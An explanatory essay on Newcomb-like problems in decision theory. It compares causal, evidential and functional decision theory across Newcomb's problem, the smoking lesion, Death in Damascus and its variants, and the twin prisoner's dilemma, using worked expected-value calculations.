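# Why Predictors and Correlated Choices Motivate Logical and Functional Decision Theory

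## Newcomb's problem and the two standard theories

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she is unsure what will result. In most of its problems, the uncertain part of the world has nothing to do with her deliberation. For example, whether it rains does not depend on whether she decides to carry an umbrella. In Newcomb-like problems, however, some state of the world correlates with the agent's choice even though the choice does not cause it. Usually this is because a predictor forecasts her choice and acts on the forecast, or because another agent reasons as she does.

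The two standard philosophical theories of rational choice, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), differ on which choice is rational in Newcomb-like problems. Dissatisfaction with both led to a newer family, the logical decision theories, which includes functional decision theory (FDT).

### The two boxes

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the problem that gave the family its name. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard it from a friend of Newcomb's in 1963 and published it in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses the now-standard figures.

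An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor whose past forecasts of this kind were right 99% of the time has already decided what to put in the opaque box and has left. She put in the million if she forecast that the agent would take only the opaque box, and nothing if she forecast that the agent would take both. The agent, who knows all this, can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing), and keeps the contents.

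| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) lists conditions that Newcomb's problem needs but that usually go unstated. The predictor is part of the physical world and does not see the future directly. The agent has plenty of time to think after the predictor fills the boxes, because any earlier thinking might have causally influenced the prediction. She plays only once, so she has no reputation to build for later rounds. She values money in proportion to its amount, so dollars can stand in for utility, the measure of how much an outcome is worth to her.

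Neal also requires the predictor to be equally accurate about people who take one box and people who take two, so 99% of one-boxers find the opaque box full and 99% of two-boxers find it empty. An overall accuracy of 99% would not guarantee this. If 99 in every 100 people took both boxes, a predictor who forecast two-boxing for everybody would be right 99% of the time without any skill, and no one-boxer would ever find the million.

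### Expected value, conditional probability and dominance

The expected value of an act is the average worth of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. You multiply the worth of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. A ticket with a one-in-ten chance of $50 has an expected value of $5.

Very often the probabilities vary with the act, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* shows why this matters with a student who is wondering whether to study for an exam. If he is going to pass, he reasons, then studying is wasted effort, and if he is going to fail, then studying is wasted effort too; so he had better not study. Let passing be worth 100 to him and let studying cost him 10. Then not studying gives him 100 instead of 90 if he passes, and 0 instead of −10 if he fails. Not studying is better in every state of the world. In the vocabulary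 of decision theory, it *dominates* studying. (Strictly, an option dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in some.)

The argument is clearly wrong, as an expected value calculation shows. Suppose his chance of passing is 90% if he studies and 40% if he does not. Studying then has an expected value of 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × (−10) = 80, while not studying has an expected value of 0.4 × 100 = 40. The dominance argument fails because whether he passes depends on whether he studies. Dominance reasoning is reliable only when the states do not depend on the act, and much of the dispute over Newcomb's problem is about what "depend" means here.

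The conditional probability P(S | A), read as "the probability of S given A", is an obvious candidate for the chance of a state S if the agent takes action A. It equals the probability that S and A are both true, divided by the probability that A is true. Suppose 1,000 people have faced Newcomb's predictor, 500 of them one-boxed, and 495 of those 500 found the million. The probability of a full box given one-boxing is then 0.495 divided by 0.5, which is 0.99.

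But conditional probabilities measure evidence, and one event can be evidence for another without causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. If it lands heads, you should think heads somewhat more likely on the next toss, because you have learned something about the coin, but the first toss does not affect the next. Studying is both evidence that the student will pass and a cause of his passing, whereas one-boxing is evidence that the box is full but does not cause it to be full.

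### The problem under each theory

On EDT, the agent should choose the act with the highest expected value conditional on her performing it:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) · u(A & S)

Here A is an act and S is a possible state of the world, such as the opaque box being full. P(S | A) is the probability of that state given the act, and u(A & S) is how much she values the outcome of doing A when the state is S. Σ sums the products over all the states. Richard Jeffrey based his 1965 theory on a formula of this kind. V(A) measures how glad she would be to learn that she was going to do A, so some writers call it the act's "news value".

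With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the sums come out as follows.

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

An agent who follows EDT therefore takes one box, and it is not a close call. (There is an odd exception. P(S | A) has no value when the probability of A is zero, since nobody can divide by zero, so an agent who is already certain that she will two-box cannot work out what one-boxing would be worth. Yudkowsky and Soares set this case aside when they attribute one-boxing to EDT.)

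On CDT, the agent should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Arbital's *Causal decision theories*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia, describes the procedure as a piece of imagining: take the universe as it will already be at the moment of action, change only the physical act, and run the laws of physics forwards. The philosopher David Lewis gave the idea this form in 1981:

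U(A) = Σ P(K) · u(A & K)

K is what Lewis called a dependency hypothesis, a full account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. P(K) is the probability she gives K, u(A & K) is the value of doing A if K is true, and Σ again means summing over every K. P(K) is not conditional on A, so she uses the same probabilities to evaluate every option.

Only two of these hypotheses matter in Newcomb's problem: that the opaque box is full whatever she does, and that it is empty whatever she does. The probability that it is full is p.

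- One-boxing: p × $1,000,000.
- Two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

Two-boxing comes out ahead by exactly $1,000 whatever the value of p, so the agent need not know, or even have an opinion about, whether the predictor filled the opaque box. This is the dominance argument again, since each figure in the lower row of the payoff table is $1,000 higher than the figure above it.

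Suppose that the agent has followed CDT for years and knows it. She expects to two-box and expects the predictor to have foreseen this, so she sets p, the probability that the opaque box is full, at only 1%. She calculates that two-boxing is worth $11,000, the same as in the EDT calculation. But she values one-boxing at only $10,000, because the box is almost certainly empty and her choice cannot change what is in it. The EDT calculation puts one-boxing at $990,000, because people who one-box nearly always find the million.

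CDT arose in answer to this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to a letter that Robert Stalnaker wrote to Lewis in 1972. Stalnaker proposed replacing the conditional probability in the expected-value formula with the probability of a conditional. The formula would then use the probability that *if she were to one-box, the forecast would have been one-boxing*, instead of the probability of a one-boxing forecast given that she one-boxes. Since the act does not affect the forecast, the probability of a one-boxing forecast is then the same for both options, and the calculation agrees with dominance. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the proposal in print in 1978 and distinguished the causal theory from the evidential theory. The several formulations that followed differ in how they represent causal dependence, but all of them recommend taking both boxes here.

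### How good the predictor has to be

A forecaster who is right 99 times in 100 about a free and thoughtful choice sounds like science fiction, and some readers dismiss the problem for that reason. EDT and CDT part company at a far lower accuracy than that. Let R be the probability that the predictor is right, the same for both choices. One-boxing then has a conditional expected value of R × $1,000,000. Two-boxing has R × $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,001,000, which simplifies to $1,001,000 − R × $1,000,000. One-boxing has the higher value when

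R × 1,000,000 > 1,001,000 − R × 1,000,000,

that is, when 2,000,000 × R > 1,001,000, or R > 0.5005. A predictor who does better than 50.05%, barely better than a coin, is good enough for EDT to favour one box.

| Accuracy of the predictor | One-boxing under EDT | Two-boxing under EDT |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 50.05% | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 60% | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 90% | $900,000 | $101,000 |
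| 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The threshold is low because $1,000,000 is much larger than $1,000. If the opaque box might hold M and the transparent one holds T, the same algebra gives a threshold of 1/2 + T/(2M). If the transparent box held $500,000 and the possible prize were still $1,000,000, the predictor would have to be right more than 75% of the time. The CDT comparison is the same in every row, with two-boxing better by $1,000.

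Neal argues that a predictor could beat the threshold today by examining each participant, learning some facts about their history, and using ordinary statistical patterns. If he is right, EDT and CDT can conflict without miraculous foresight, although an agent's intuitions may well be weaker with a predictor that is 60% accurate than with one that is 99% accurate.

### How philosophers divide, and a third family of theories

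Nozick reported that almost everyone he asked found the answer obvious, but that they split about evenly on what it was. Professional philosophers are still split. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports the latest PhilPapers survey, which ran in October and November 2020. Of the 1,071 respondents who answered the Newcomb question, 39% accepted or leaned towards taking two boxes and 31% towards taking one, according to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*. Most of the others were undecided or gave some other answer. A further 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer it.

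Specialists lean much further towards two-boxing. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a post on the forum LessWrong, breaks the answers down by field and reports that 73% of decision theorists favoured two boxes and 21% one. The group had only 48 people, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the gap is wide. Outside philosophy, one-boxing seems to be more popular. When Martin Gardner presented the problem in *Scientific American* in the 1970s, 652 readers sent in an answer, and 483 of them, about 74%, would have taken one box. Those respondents were self-selected, and the poll is half a century old. Even so, both answers clearly attract many people who have thought about the question, and Neal, writing 57 years after Nozick's paper, still finds no consensus.

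Logical decision theories are a family of views on which you should choose as if you were settling the output of your decision procedure wherever anyone computes or predicts it. Under CDT, you choose as if you were settling only your physical act. Logical decision theories developed largely outside academic philosophy. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed updateless decision theory in 2009. In this theory, the agent selects a policy, a plan that assigns an act to each observation she might make, and does not reopen the choice after making an observation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out timeless decision theory in a 2010 paper. According to *Newcomb's Problem*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, this theory adds to the agent's causal picture of the world the logical fact of what her algorithm outputs, which affects both the forecast and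 the act. In 2017 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares introduced FDT, and in 2020 Benjamin Levinstein and Soares presented it to academic philosophers in *The Journal of Philosophy*. On FDT, an agent should treat her decision as the output of her decision function, a fixed mathematical function that takes her beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act, and she should ask which output would have the best result. An FDT agent takes one box because, on this view, a competent forecast of her choice depends on that same output.

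## Why a reliable prediction seems to depend on the choice it predicts

A prediction comes before the choice it predicts, and nobody in this debate thinks the choice causes the prediction. Even so, many people find it hard to imagine taking both boxes without also imagining that the predictor foresaw it. They feel that if they had been going to choose differently, a predictor who is right 99 times in 100 would almost certainly have made a different prediction. FDT starts from this intuition. The easiest way to examine it is to compare this problem with one in which the choice is also correlated with an earlier fact, but most people have no such intuition.

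### The smoking lesion

The usual example is the smoking lesion problem, which Brian Skyrms published in 1980. In its imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer. An arterial lesion makes people who have it love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal lung cancer, which only 1% of people without the lesion get. The agent cannot find out whether she has the lesion or do anything about it. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, smoking is worth $1,000 to her and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000.

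| | No cancer | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent refrains | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent smokes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Each payoff equals the corresponding one in Newcomb's problem. If we also assume that everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does, the probabilities are the same too. A person who refrains has a 99% chance of escaping the cancer, and a person who smokes has a 1% chance. The earlier calculations therefore still apply. On EDT, refraining is worth $990,000 and smoking $11,000, so the agent should refrain. On CDT, smoking is better by $1,000 however likely the cancer is, so she should smoke.

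Gibbard and Harper pointed out in 1978 that Newcomb's problem matches the smoking problem, and they argued that a rational agent has to treat the two alike, either one-boxing and refraining from smoking or two-boxing and smoking. Yet many people want to one-box *and* smoke. They think it's silly to give up a pleasure merely to avoid bad news about their arteries, but they see giving up the $1,000 as the way people get a million. Someone who faced both problems repeatedly would also end up best off by doing this.

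Causal decision theorists have used the match between Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem to argue against one-boxing. They say that refraining from smoking is plainly irrational and that one-boxing is the same mistake, because leaving the $1,000 cannot fill the box, just as not smoking cannot remove a lesion. Anyone who wants to one-box and smoke has to find a difference between the problems that is not in the table.

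### Two calculators

Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the difference between Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem to how the correlation arises. Newcomb's predictor builds a model of the agent, whether in her head, on paper or on a computer, and works out what the model would do. The lesion causes both a taste for tobacco and a tumour in some people without modelling their reasoning, and would do so whatever they concluded about smoking.

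The agent and the predictor's model of her are compared to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. The calculators may differ in design, but both work properly, and when someone enters 6288 + 1048 into each, both show 7336. Neither display affects the other, but anyone who has read one can be fairly sure what the other shows. It would be strange to imagine one showing 3159 and the other still showing 7336 while both were working properly. They agree because they are computing the same sum. On this view, the agent and the predictor's model likewise agree because both are working through the same reasoning.

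The agreement need not be perfect. A cosmic ray might strike one of the calculators, or the reader might misread a digit. These possibilities make one display less than conclusive evidence about the other, but the reason for expecting them to match remains. Something similar is true of a predictor who errs once in 100 times. By contrast, if the calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, that is only a coincidence, and the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the buyer in Paris had chosen a green one.

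Two calculators would agree even without a common cause, such as the shared history behind the design of calculators on Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two calculators on different sides of the universe, one built by humans and the other by aliens who discovered arithmetic independently. Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between such calculators subjunctive dependence, which holds between two things when both depend on the output of the same function, whether or not either causes the other.

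When an agent who thinks in this way imagines two-boxing, she also imagines that the predictor's model of her two-boxes, and so that the box is probably empty. When she imagines smoking, she has no reason to imagine a change in whether she has the lesion, so her chance of cancer stays the same. The same rule therefore leads her to one-box and to smoke.

A causal decision theorist can accept every fact about the calculators and still take both boxes. Suppose someone tampers with the calculator in Paris so that it displays 3159. The one in Tokyo still shows 7336. Causal and functional decision theorists disagree about whether choosing is more like this tampering or more like the sum having a different answer. Under CDT, the agent compares her options by imagining a change to her own act alone. Under FDT, she imagines a different answer, which is awkward because the sum could not have had a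 different answer, so she must reason from an impossible supposition. The calculator example makes the intuition precise but does not show that it is right. It is also a much better fit for a predictor who retraces the agent's reasoning than for one who relies on, say, her age.

### What a causal decision theorist would pay for

Another way to separate the two problems uses only CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares take it from Yudkowsky's 2010 paper and a 2004 paper by Burgess, a causal decision theorist. A CDT agent is offered two precommitments. One binds her to take a single box and takes effect before the predictor forecasts her choice. The other binds her not to smoke and takes effect before any cancer spreads.

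She would eagerly bind herself to taking one box. She values the game at only $11,000 if she remains free to choose, as calculated earlier, but expects $990,000 if she is bound, so it would make sense for her to pay up to $979,000 for the binding. Promising not to smoke would deprive her of a pleasure worth $1,000 without changing her chance of cancer, so somebody would have to pay her to make that promise.

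So by CDT's own standards, the two problems differ in a way that matters to a decision. This weakens the argument that because refraining is irrational, one-boxing must be too.

Even if an agent should bind herself in advance to taking only one box, it does not follow that she should take only one if she is still free to choose. Binding herself comes before the prediction and helps cause it, whereas a free choice comes after the prediction and does not affect it. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Burgess accepts that it can be rational to bind yourself to an act that would not be rational if you were free. On this view, it can be worth having a disposition that leads to an irrational act.

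### Why the lesion is a poor example

Yudkowsky and Soares do not, in fact, think much of the smoking lesion. They call it "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it.

One trouble is that the lesion is supposed to make people smoke by making them love smoking, and people usually know what they love. An agent who feels the craving already has evidence that her arteries are at risk, and lighting a cigarette gives her no more, so an EDT agent can smoke. Ellery Eells set out this argument, the "tickle defence", in 1984. To block it, we have to suppose that the agent decides without knowing her own desires, which Eells considered unrealistic.

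The statistics are also a problem. Suppose the agent follows EDT and lives among people who all do the same. By the usual reasoning, none of them smokes, with or without the lesion. Smoking and the lesion are then uncorrelated in this population, so she has no reason to refrain. For the 99% and the 1% to be true, other people must decide differently from her, and she must not know it. The objection to EDT therefore relies on a choice she makes because of false beliefs built into the problem.

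The wish to both one-box and smoke is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears. Some people who feel it are probably picturing a smoker who knows she wants a cigarette, which is a different problem from the one in the table.

### Death in Damascus

Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, look for firmer ground. They grant that intuitions about Newcomb's problem are too divided to settle anything, and they offer three problems whose answers they think much less open to dispute. EDT and FDT agree on all three, so the three problems tell only against CDT. (Against EDT, Levinstein and Soares use a blackmail case in place of the smoking lesion.)

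The oldest of the three comes from Gibbard and Harper. You are in Damascus, and Death knocks on your door to say that he is coming for you tomorrow. You can stay, or you can pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. Death fixed his destination yesterday, on the basis of a forecast of where you would be, and he cannot change it now. If the two of you are in the same city tomorrow, you die; otherwise you live, which is worth $1,000 to you. Death's forecasts of your actions are perfect, and you know all of this. (Levinstein and Soares add that a nearly perfect Death would serve just as well.)

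| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| You stay | $0 | $1,000 |
| You flee | $999 | −$1 |

Neither option dominates the other, so a CDT agent's choice depends on where she thinks Death is. Let q be the probability that he is in Damascus. Staying is worth $1,000 × (1 − q), and fleeing is worth $1,000 × q − $1. Since Death is never wrong, q must equal the probability she assigns to staying.

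This makes her position unstable. If she is confident she will stay, she thinks Death is in Damascus and fleeing would save her. If she then becomes confident she will flee, she thinks Death is in Aleppo and she should stay.

James Joyce and Frank Arntzenius, building on a model by Skyrms, have both tried to show how a CDT agent can deliberate her way out of this. In Joyce's account, she must not act on her first calculation. Suppose she begins 90% sure that she will stay, so that staying is worth $100 and fleeing $899. Since she takes herself to be rational, she should treat the fact that fleeing looks better as evidence that she will flee, and hence that Death is waiting in Aleppo. She raises her probability of fleeing a little and calculates again.

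| Probability that she stays | Value of staying | Value of fleeing |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $100 | $899 |
| 70% | $300 | $699 |
| 50.05% | $499.50 | $499.50 |
| 30% | $700 | $299 |

Above 50.05%, she leans more towards Aleppo when she compares the options, and below it she leans less towards Aleppo. At 50.05% she values both options equally, so further calculation gives her no new evidence and she stops deliberating.

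Joyce holds that she may then go to either city. On Levinstein and Soares's reading, Arntzenius thinks that CDT ultimately settles only what she should believe at this point and leaves open which act is rational. His proposal ends in a "mixed" decision, which assigns probabilities to the acts instead of selecting one. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, objects that in many such problems the proposal depends on an incorrect way of calculating expected utilities, and tentatively prefers Joyce's account.

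Levinstein and Soares let the agent flip a mental coin weighted 50.05% towards staying, but they stipulate that Death can foresee how it lands. She stays slightly more than half the time and pays $1 to flee the rest of the time. Either way she dies, as she knew she would. An FDT agent reasons that Death will be wherever she decides to go, so paying $1 to flee would not save her, and she stays at home.

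Taken alone, this is a modest objection to CDT, since only $1 is at stake and Joyce's account permits staying. The figure of $499.50 is more troubling because it is what the agent's options would be worth if she had about an even chance of living, and she believes she has none. Joyce lets the agent's expectations about Death follow her expectations about herself, which is already a good part of what FDT's defenders want. But when she compares the two cities, she holds Death's location fixed and varies only her own. The online post *Making equilibrium CDT into FDT in one+ easy step* argues that Joyce's view is a partial version of FDT.

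### A coin that Death cannot predict

In 2014, Arif Ahmed's "Dicing with Death" turned this oddity into a direct objection to CDT. Levinstein and Soares call their version Random Coin. Fleeing to Aleppo is now free, but a stranger offers to sell you a truly random coin for $1. If you buy it, its flip determines which city you go to. Death can foresee whether you will buy the coin, but he can only guess how it will land. If you do not buy it, he still predicts perfectly where you will go.

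Buying the coin gives you a 50% chance of living, and refusing it means certain death. Most people would buy it. A CDT agent calculates the following values, where q is again her probability that Death is in Damascus.

- Staying: $1,000 × (1 − q).
- Fleeing: $1,000 × q.
- Buying the coin: half of $1,000, less the $1 fee, which is $499 wherever Death is.

The values of staying and fleeing always add up to $1,000, so the larger is at least $500. The coin is therefore never the best option, however much more she thinks about q, so she turns it down.

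The $499 is an accurate estimate of what people who buy the coin get on average. The $500 is false, because people who refuse the coin get nothing, and the agent knows this. If she compared the options by what she actually expects to follow from each, she would pay up to $500 for the coin, but under CDT she refuses it even at $1. According to people who hold the first intuition, her mistake is to imagine going to Aleppo while Death waits for her in Damascus, even though Death can foresee everything about her except how the coin lands.

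Levinstein and Soares claim only that this defeats Joyce's and Arntzenius's versions of CDT. They leave open the possibility that another version would have her buy the coin. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who calls himself a friend of CDT, explores this possibility in his 2017 blog post *Dicing with death*. If deliberation leaves the agent undecided between the cities, something else has to break the tie. Schwarz points out that the outcome then depends on whether Death can foresee how the tie breaks. He compares the average results in four cases, given here in the dollars used above.

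| What Death can foresee | CDT agent | EDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | $500 | $499 |
| The coin but not the tie-break | $500 | $0 |
| The tie-break but not the coin | $0 | $499 |
| Both | $0 | $0 |

The EDT column gives the result of an act that EDT permits, such as going straight to Aleppo when Death can foresee the coin. CDT does better in two rows, although an EDT agent would presumably do as well if she could also leave the choice to her own unforeseeable indecision. Ahmed's objection depends on the row in which Death can foresee the tie-break but not the coin.

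Schwarz denies that deliberation ends in indecision in that row. If the agent is undecided and Death has foreseen how the tie will break, she is sure to die, so remaining undecided is worth nothing to her. Going to Aleppo, staying in Damascus and tossing the coin all look better, so indecision is not a stable end to her deliberation. Settling on either city is not stable either, because the other would then look better. If she settled on the coin, Death would have had to guess, so going straight to Aleppo would give her the same even chance and save her the dollar.

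No state of mind is stable here, and strictly speaking, CDT does not permit any choice. Schwarz suggests that decision theory may give no answer, or may need a further rule for ranking the unstable states. If the agent ranks them by how well she expects to do in each, resolving to toss the coin comes first.

This reply also applies to Death in Damascus, where it is less helpful to Joyce. Levinstein and Soares let Death foresee the agent's mental coin, so by Schwarz's reasoning the 50.05% state is not a resting point in their version. The reply's obvious drawback is that it leaves the agent without advice, and Schwarz himself was still dissatisfied in 2021. He wanted a theory that someone could use to build an ideal agent, and such a theory would have to give instructions even when no option is stable.

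In *On Dicing with Death*, a London School of Economics dissertation, Lu (2018) accepts Ahmed's arithmetic but doubts that the story makes sense. William Harper suggested in 1986 that a CDT agent in this predicament would reason herself into choosing at random. If she can do that, and Death cannot foresee the result, then CDT is right not to pay for the coin, because she can randomize for free. Ahmed's argument therefore requires that Death can foresee how she breaks a tie but not how a coin lands.

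Death might try to predict her choice by fitting statistical models to her past behaviour, but this would not help him much. She has no record of such meetings, and if she had survived many of them, she would have little reason to trust his forecasts. He might instead simulate her thinking. Lu argues that this would show him that her reasoning ends in a tie, but not how she breaks it, because whatever breaks the tie is not reasoning.

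I don't expect that argument to persuade Levinstein and Soares, who treat the agent's mental coin as a fixed process whose pattern she cannot detect. Someone else could coherently know more about that process than she does. But Lu has found a real difference between this case and the calculator case. If Death foresees how the mental coin lands, he foresees something besides her reasons, while the first intuition was about a predictor who retraces the agent's reasoning.

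Lu also tries to explain away the urge to buy the coin, using two penalty kicks. In both, you face a goalkeeper who saves 99% of penalties, and you carry a gadget that randomises the direction of your kick but leaves you with a small scar. If the goalkeeper reads your movements as you run up, you should use the gadget because it ruins the evidence he is about to use, and CDT agrees. Now suppose he decides which way to dive as you walk onto the pitch, then dives with his eyes shut. Lu thinks the gadget would then only give you a scar, and that people want Death's coin only because they confuse this goalkeeper with the first.

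That seems to me to restate the disagreement. If the goalkeeper saves 99% of ordinary kicks with his eyes shut, ordinary kickers score once in 100 attempts and kickers with the gadget score about half the time, so a reader who wanted the coin will also want the gadget. Lu admits that refusing the coin is highly counterintuitive, and that causal decision theorists will fare badly if the story is coherent and they cannot randomise for themselves.

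### Death on Olympus

Levinstein and Soares designed their last problem to challenge the versions of CDT that might handle Random Coin. You can stay in Damascus, travel to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Death has again gone where he predicted you would be. Escaping him is worth $1,000 to you. If you die on Olympus, you get to talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501 to you, so you gain $500 after the cost of the climb. If you climb and survive, you lose $1 overall.

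| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| You go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| You stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| You climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Wherever Death is, the climb (the bottom row) pays less than either going to Aleppo or staying in Damascus. Since the agent's choice does not cause Death's location, each city dominates the climb, and a CDT agent rules it out. She goes to one of the cities, Death is there, and she gets nothing. If Death's forecast is perfect, only the three cells in which he and the agent are in the same place can occur. These pay $0 for each city and $500 for the climb, so an EDT or FDT agent climbs.

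Joyce's and Arntzenius's accounts don't help in this case, because deliberation changes the agent's probabilities and the climb is worse than either city at *every* set of probabilities. Levinstein and Soares conclude that every standard version of CDT rules out the climb. They allow one possible exception, a very non-standard version by Wolfgang Spohn that also recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

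Schwarz's suggestion about ranking unstable states can favor a dominated act here. If Death can foresee how the agent breaks ties, none of her options is stable, and she expects to do best by resolving to climb. A causal decision theorist who adopted the ranking would have to accept that recommendation or exclude dominated acts beforehand, and excluding them would put her back in one of the cities with Death.

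Harper's chance device would help more. An agent who could randomise between the cities unpredictably and for free would survive half the time and average $500, the same as the climber. But Levinstein and Soares could easily repair the case by making the conversation with the gods worth $100 more. The climber would then be ahead again, and each city would still dominate the climb.

So Death on Olympus counts against more versions of CDT than Random Coin does, but I think it is weaker as independent evidence. Without Damascus, it is Newcomb's problem with different numbers. Aleppo is better than Olympus wherever Death is, but a correctly predicted trip to Olympus is better than a correctly predicted trip to Aleppo. Someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem can refuse to climb Olympus for the same reason, and Levinstein and Soares grant that Newcomb's problem does not settle the dispute.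 In Random Coin, however, neither city dominates the coin, so a causal decision theorist cannot appeal to dominance when she refuses it.

Any list of cases in which CDT agents end up worse off also faces a general reply. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, argues that for almost any two theories somebody can construct a case in which one does better on average than the other, and he gives a case with a series of choices in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT. This is a fair answer to anyone who compares the theories only by their winnings in these three problems. It does not remove the difficulty in Random Coin, where the CDT agent values refusing the coin at $500 or more while believing that she will die if she refuses it.

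## Why people who reason alike might treat their choices as one

Newcomb's problem involves a predictor, but a similar intuition arises without one. Suppose two people face the same decision, know they think alike, and cannot influence each other. Many people feel that each should choose as if choosing for both.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Yudkowsky and Soares open their paper with such a case, a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins. (In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.) The agent and her twin must choose without communicating, and each knows that the other reasons in the same way from the same considerations. The table gives the agent's winnings, and the twin's follow the same pattern.

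| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A CDT agent reasons that nothing she does will affect her twin and that defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does, so she defects. Her twin reasons the same way, and they each get $1,000.

An FDT agent starts from the fact that her twin is going through this very piece of reasoning. If it ends in cooperation, both cooperate and she gets $1,000,000. If it ends in defection, both defect and she gets $1,000. She prefers the million, so she cooperates, and so does her twin. (An EDT agent cooperates too, because it would be good news to learn that she had.)

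The argument from likeness is much older than FDT. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces it to Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s and quotes a version by J. V. Howard. In Howard's version, Row knows that Column is rational, very similar to himself and in the same situation. Column will therefore make the same choice as Row, just as two good students who add up the same figures will get the same total. This leaves Row with only two outcomes to compare, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and mutual cooperation is better.

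A causal decision theorist can agree that the twins will choose alike and still reject the conclusion, just as she can accept the facts about the two calculators and still take both boxes. Suppose both twins have defected. According to CDT, if one had cooperated, the other would still have defected, and the cooperator would have got nothing. According to FDT, the other would have cooperated too, and both would be rich.

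### Lewis's argument that it is Newcomb's problem

The twins' table is the same as the table for Newcomb's problem, except for the labels. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that a prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb's problems side by side, one for each prisoner.

In his telling, each prisoner can take a transparent box containing $1,000, which counts as defecting. A prisoner who leaves the box gets no reward for doing so, but the other prisoner then receives $1,000,000. Each prisoner therefore knows that she can take the thousand or leave it, that she may also get a million but her choice cannot affect whether she gets it, and that she will get it if and only if the other prisoner leaves his thousand. Somebody facing Newcomb's predictor knows the same things, except that her million depends on a prediction that she will leave the thousand.

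Lewis removes this difference by keeping only the features of the prediction that matter. The prediction need not come before the choice, as long as the choice cannot affect it. Nobody has to believe it either, since a machine could run a process that tends to match her choice and pay out according to the result. The process could be a simulation that puts a replica of her in a replica of her predicament and checks whether it takes the thousand. The replica could be an atom-for-atom copy, a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus, and it could be a poor likeness. The easiest replica to find is another person in the same predicament, such as the other prisoner.

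The other player does not have to be a good replica of the agent. Let *a* be the agent's probability that they will make the same choice if she defects, and *b* her probability that they will make the same choice if she cooperates. Together with the payoffs, these probabilities determine the conditional expected value of each choice.

- Cooperating: b × $1,000,000.
- Defecting: a × $1,000 + (1 − a) × $1,001,000 = $1,001,000 − a × $1,000,000.

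Cooperating has the higher value when *a* + *b* is more than 1.001, that is, when the average of the two probabilities is above 0.5005. If *a* and *b* are equal, each must be above 50.05%, the same threshold as for the predictor's accuracy in Newcomb's problem.

As with the predictor, a high overall rate of matching doesn't by itself make the theories conflict, because it could simply mean that most prisoners defect. The theories conflict only if she thinks the other prisoner is more likely to cooperate if she cooperates than if she defects. With these prizes, a difference of more than a tenth of a percentage point is enough.

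Lewis still thought it rational to defect "no matter how much alike the two partners may be", and to take both boxes for the same reason. He used the equivalence between the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem to answer people who refused to have intuitions about anything as fanciful as Newcomb's predictor. Prisoner's dilemmas are common in real life, so a theory of rational choice has to deal with them.

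Some philosophers deny the equivalence. J. Howard Sobel argued in 1985 that a prisoner can be almost certain of matching her partner without being in a Newcomb's problem. She may be almost certain that she will defect and, on separate grounds, that he will too. If she considers cooperating, she still expects him to defect, so her choice is not evidence about his. In *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, Badici (2023) accepts that there are such cases but replies that Lewis was talking about similar reasoning, which is more than a similar decision. That seems right, and it helps explain why people want to cooperate with a twin. They are moved by the fact that the two reason alike, rather than by the bare expectation that they will choose alike.

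Bermúdez argued in 2013 that prisoners who know they are reliable replicas of each other are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, presumably because neither can seriously expect to exploit the other. Badici answers that Lewis never assumed high reliability. When the chance that the prisoners choose alike is 51%, EDT and CDT already disagree, and all four outcomes are still possible. The objection is stronger against perfect twins, since only two of the four outcomes in their table can occur. But even if their situation isn't called a prisoner's dilemma, each twin still has to decide what to do.

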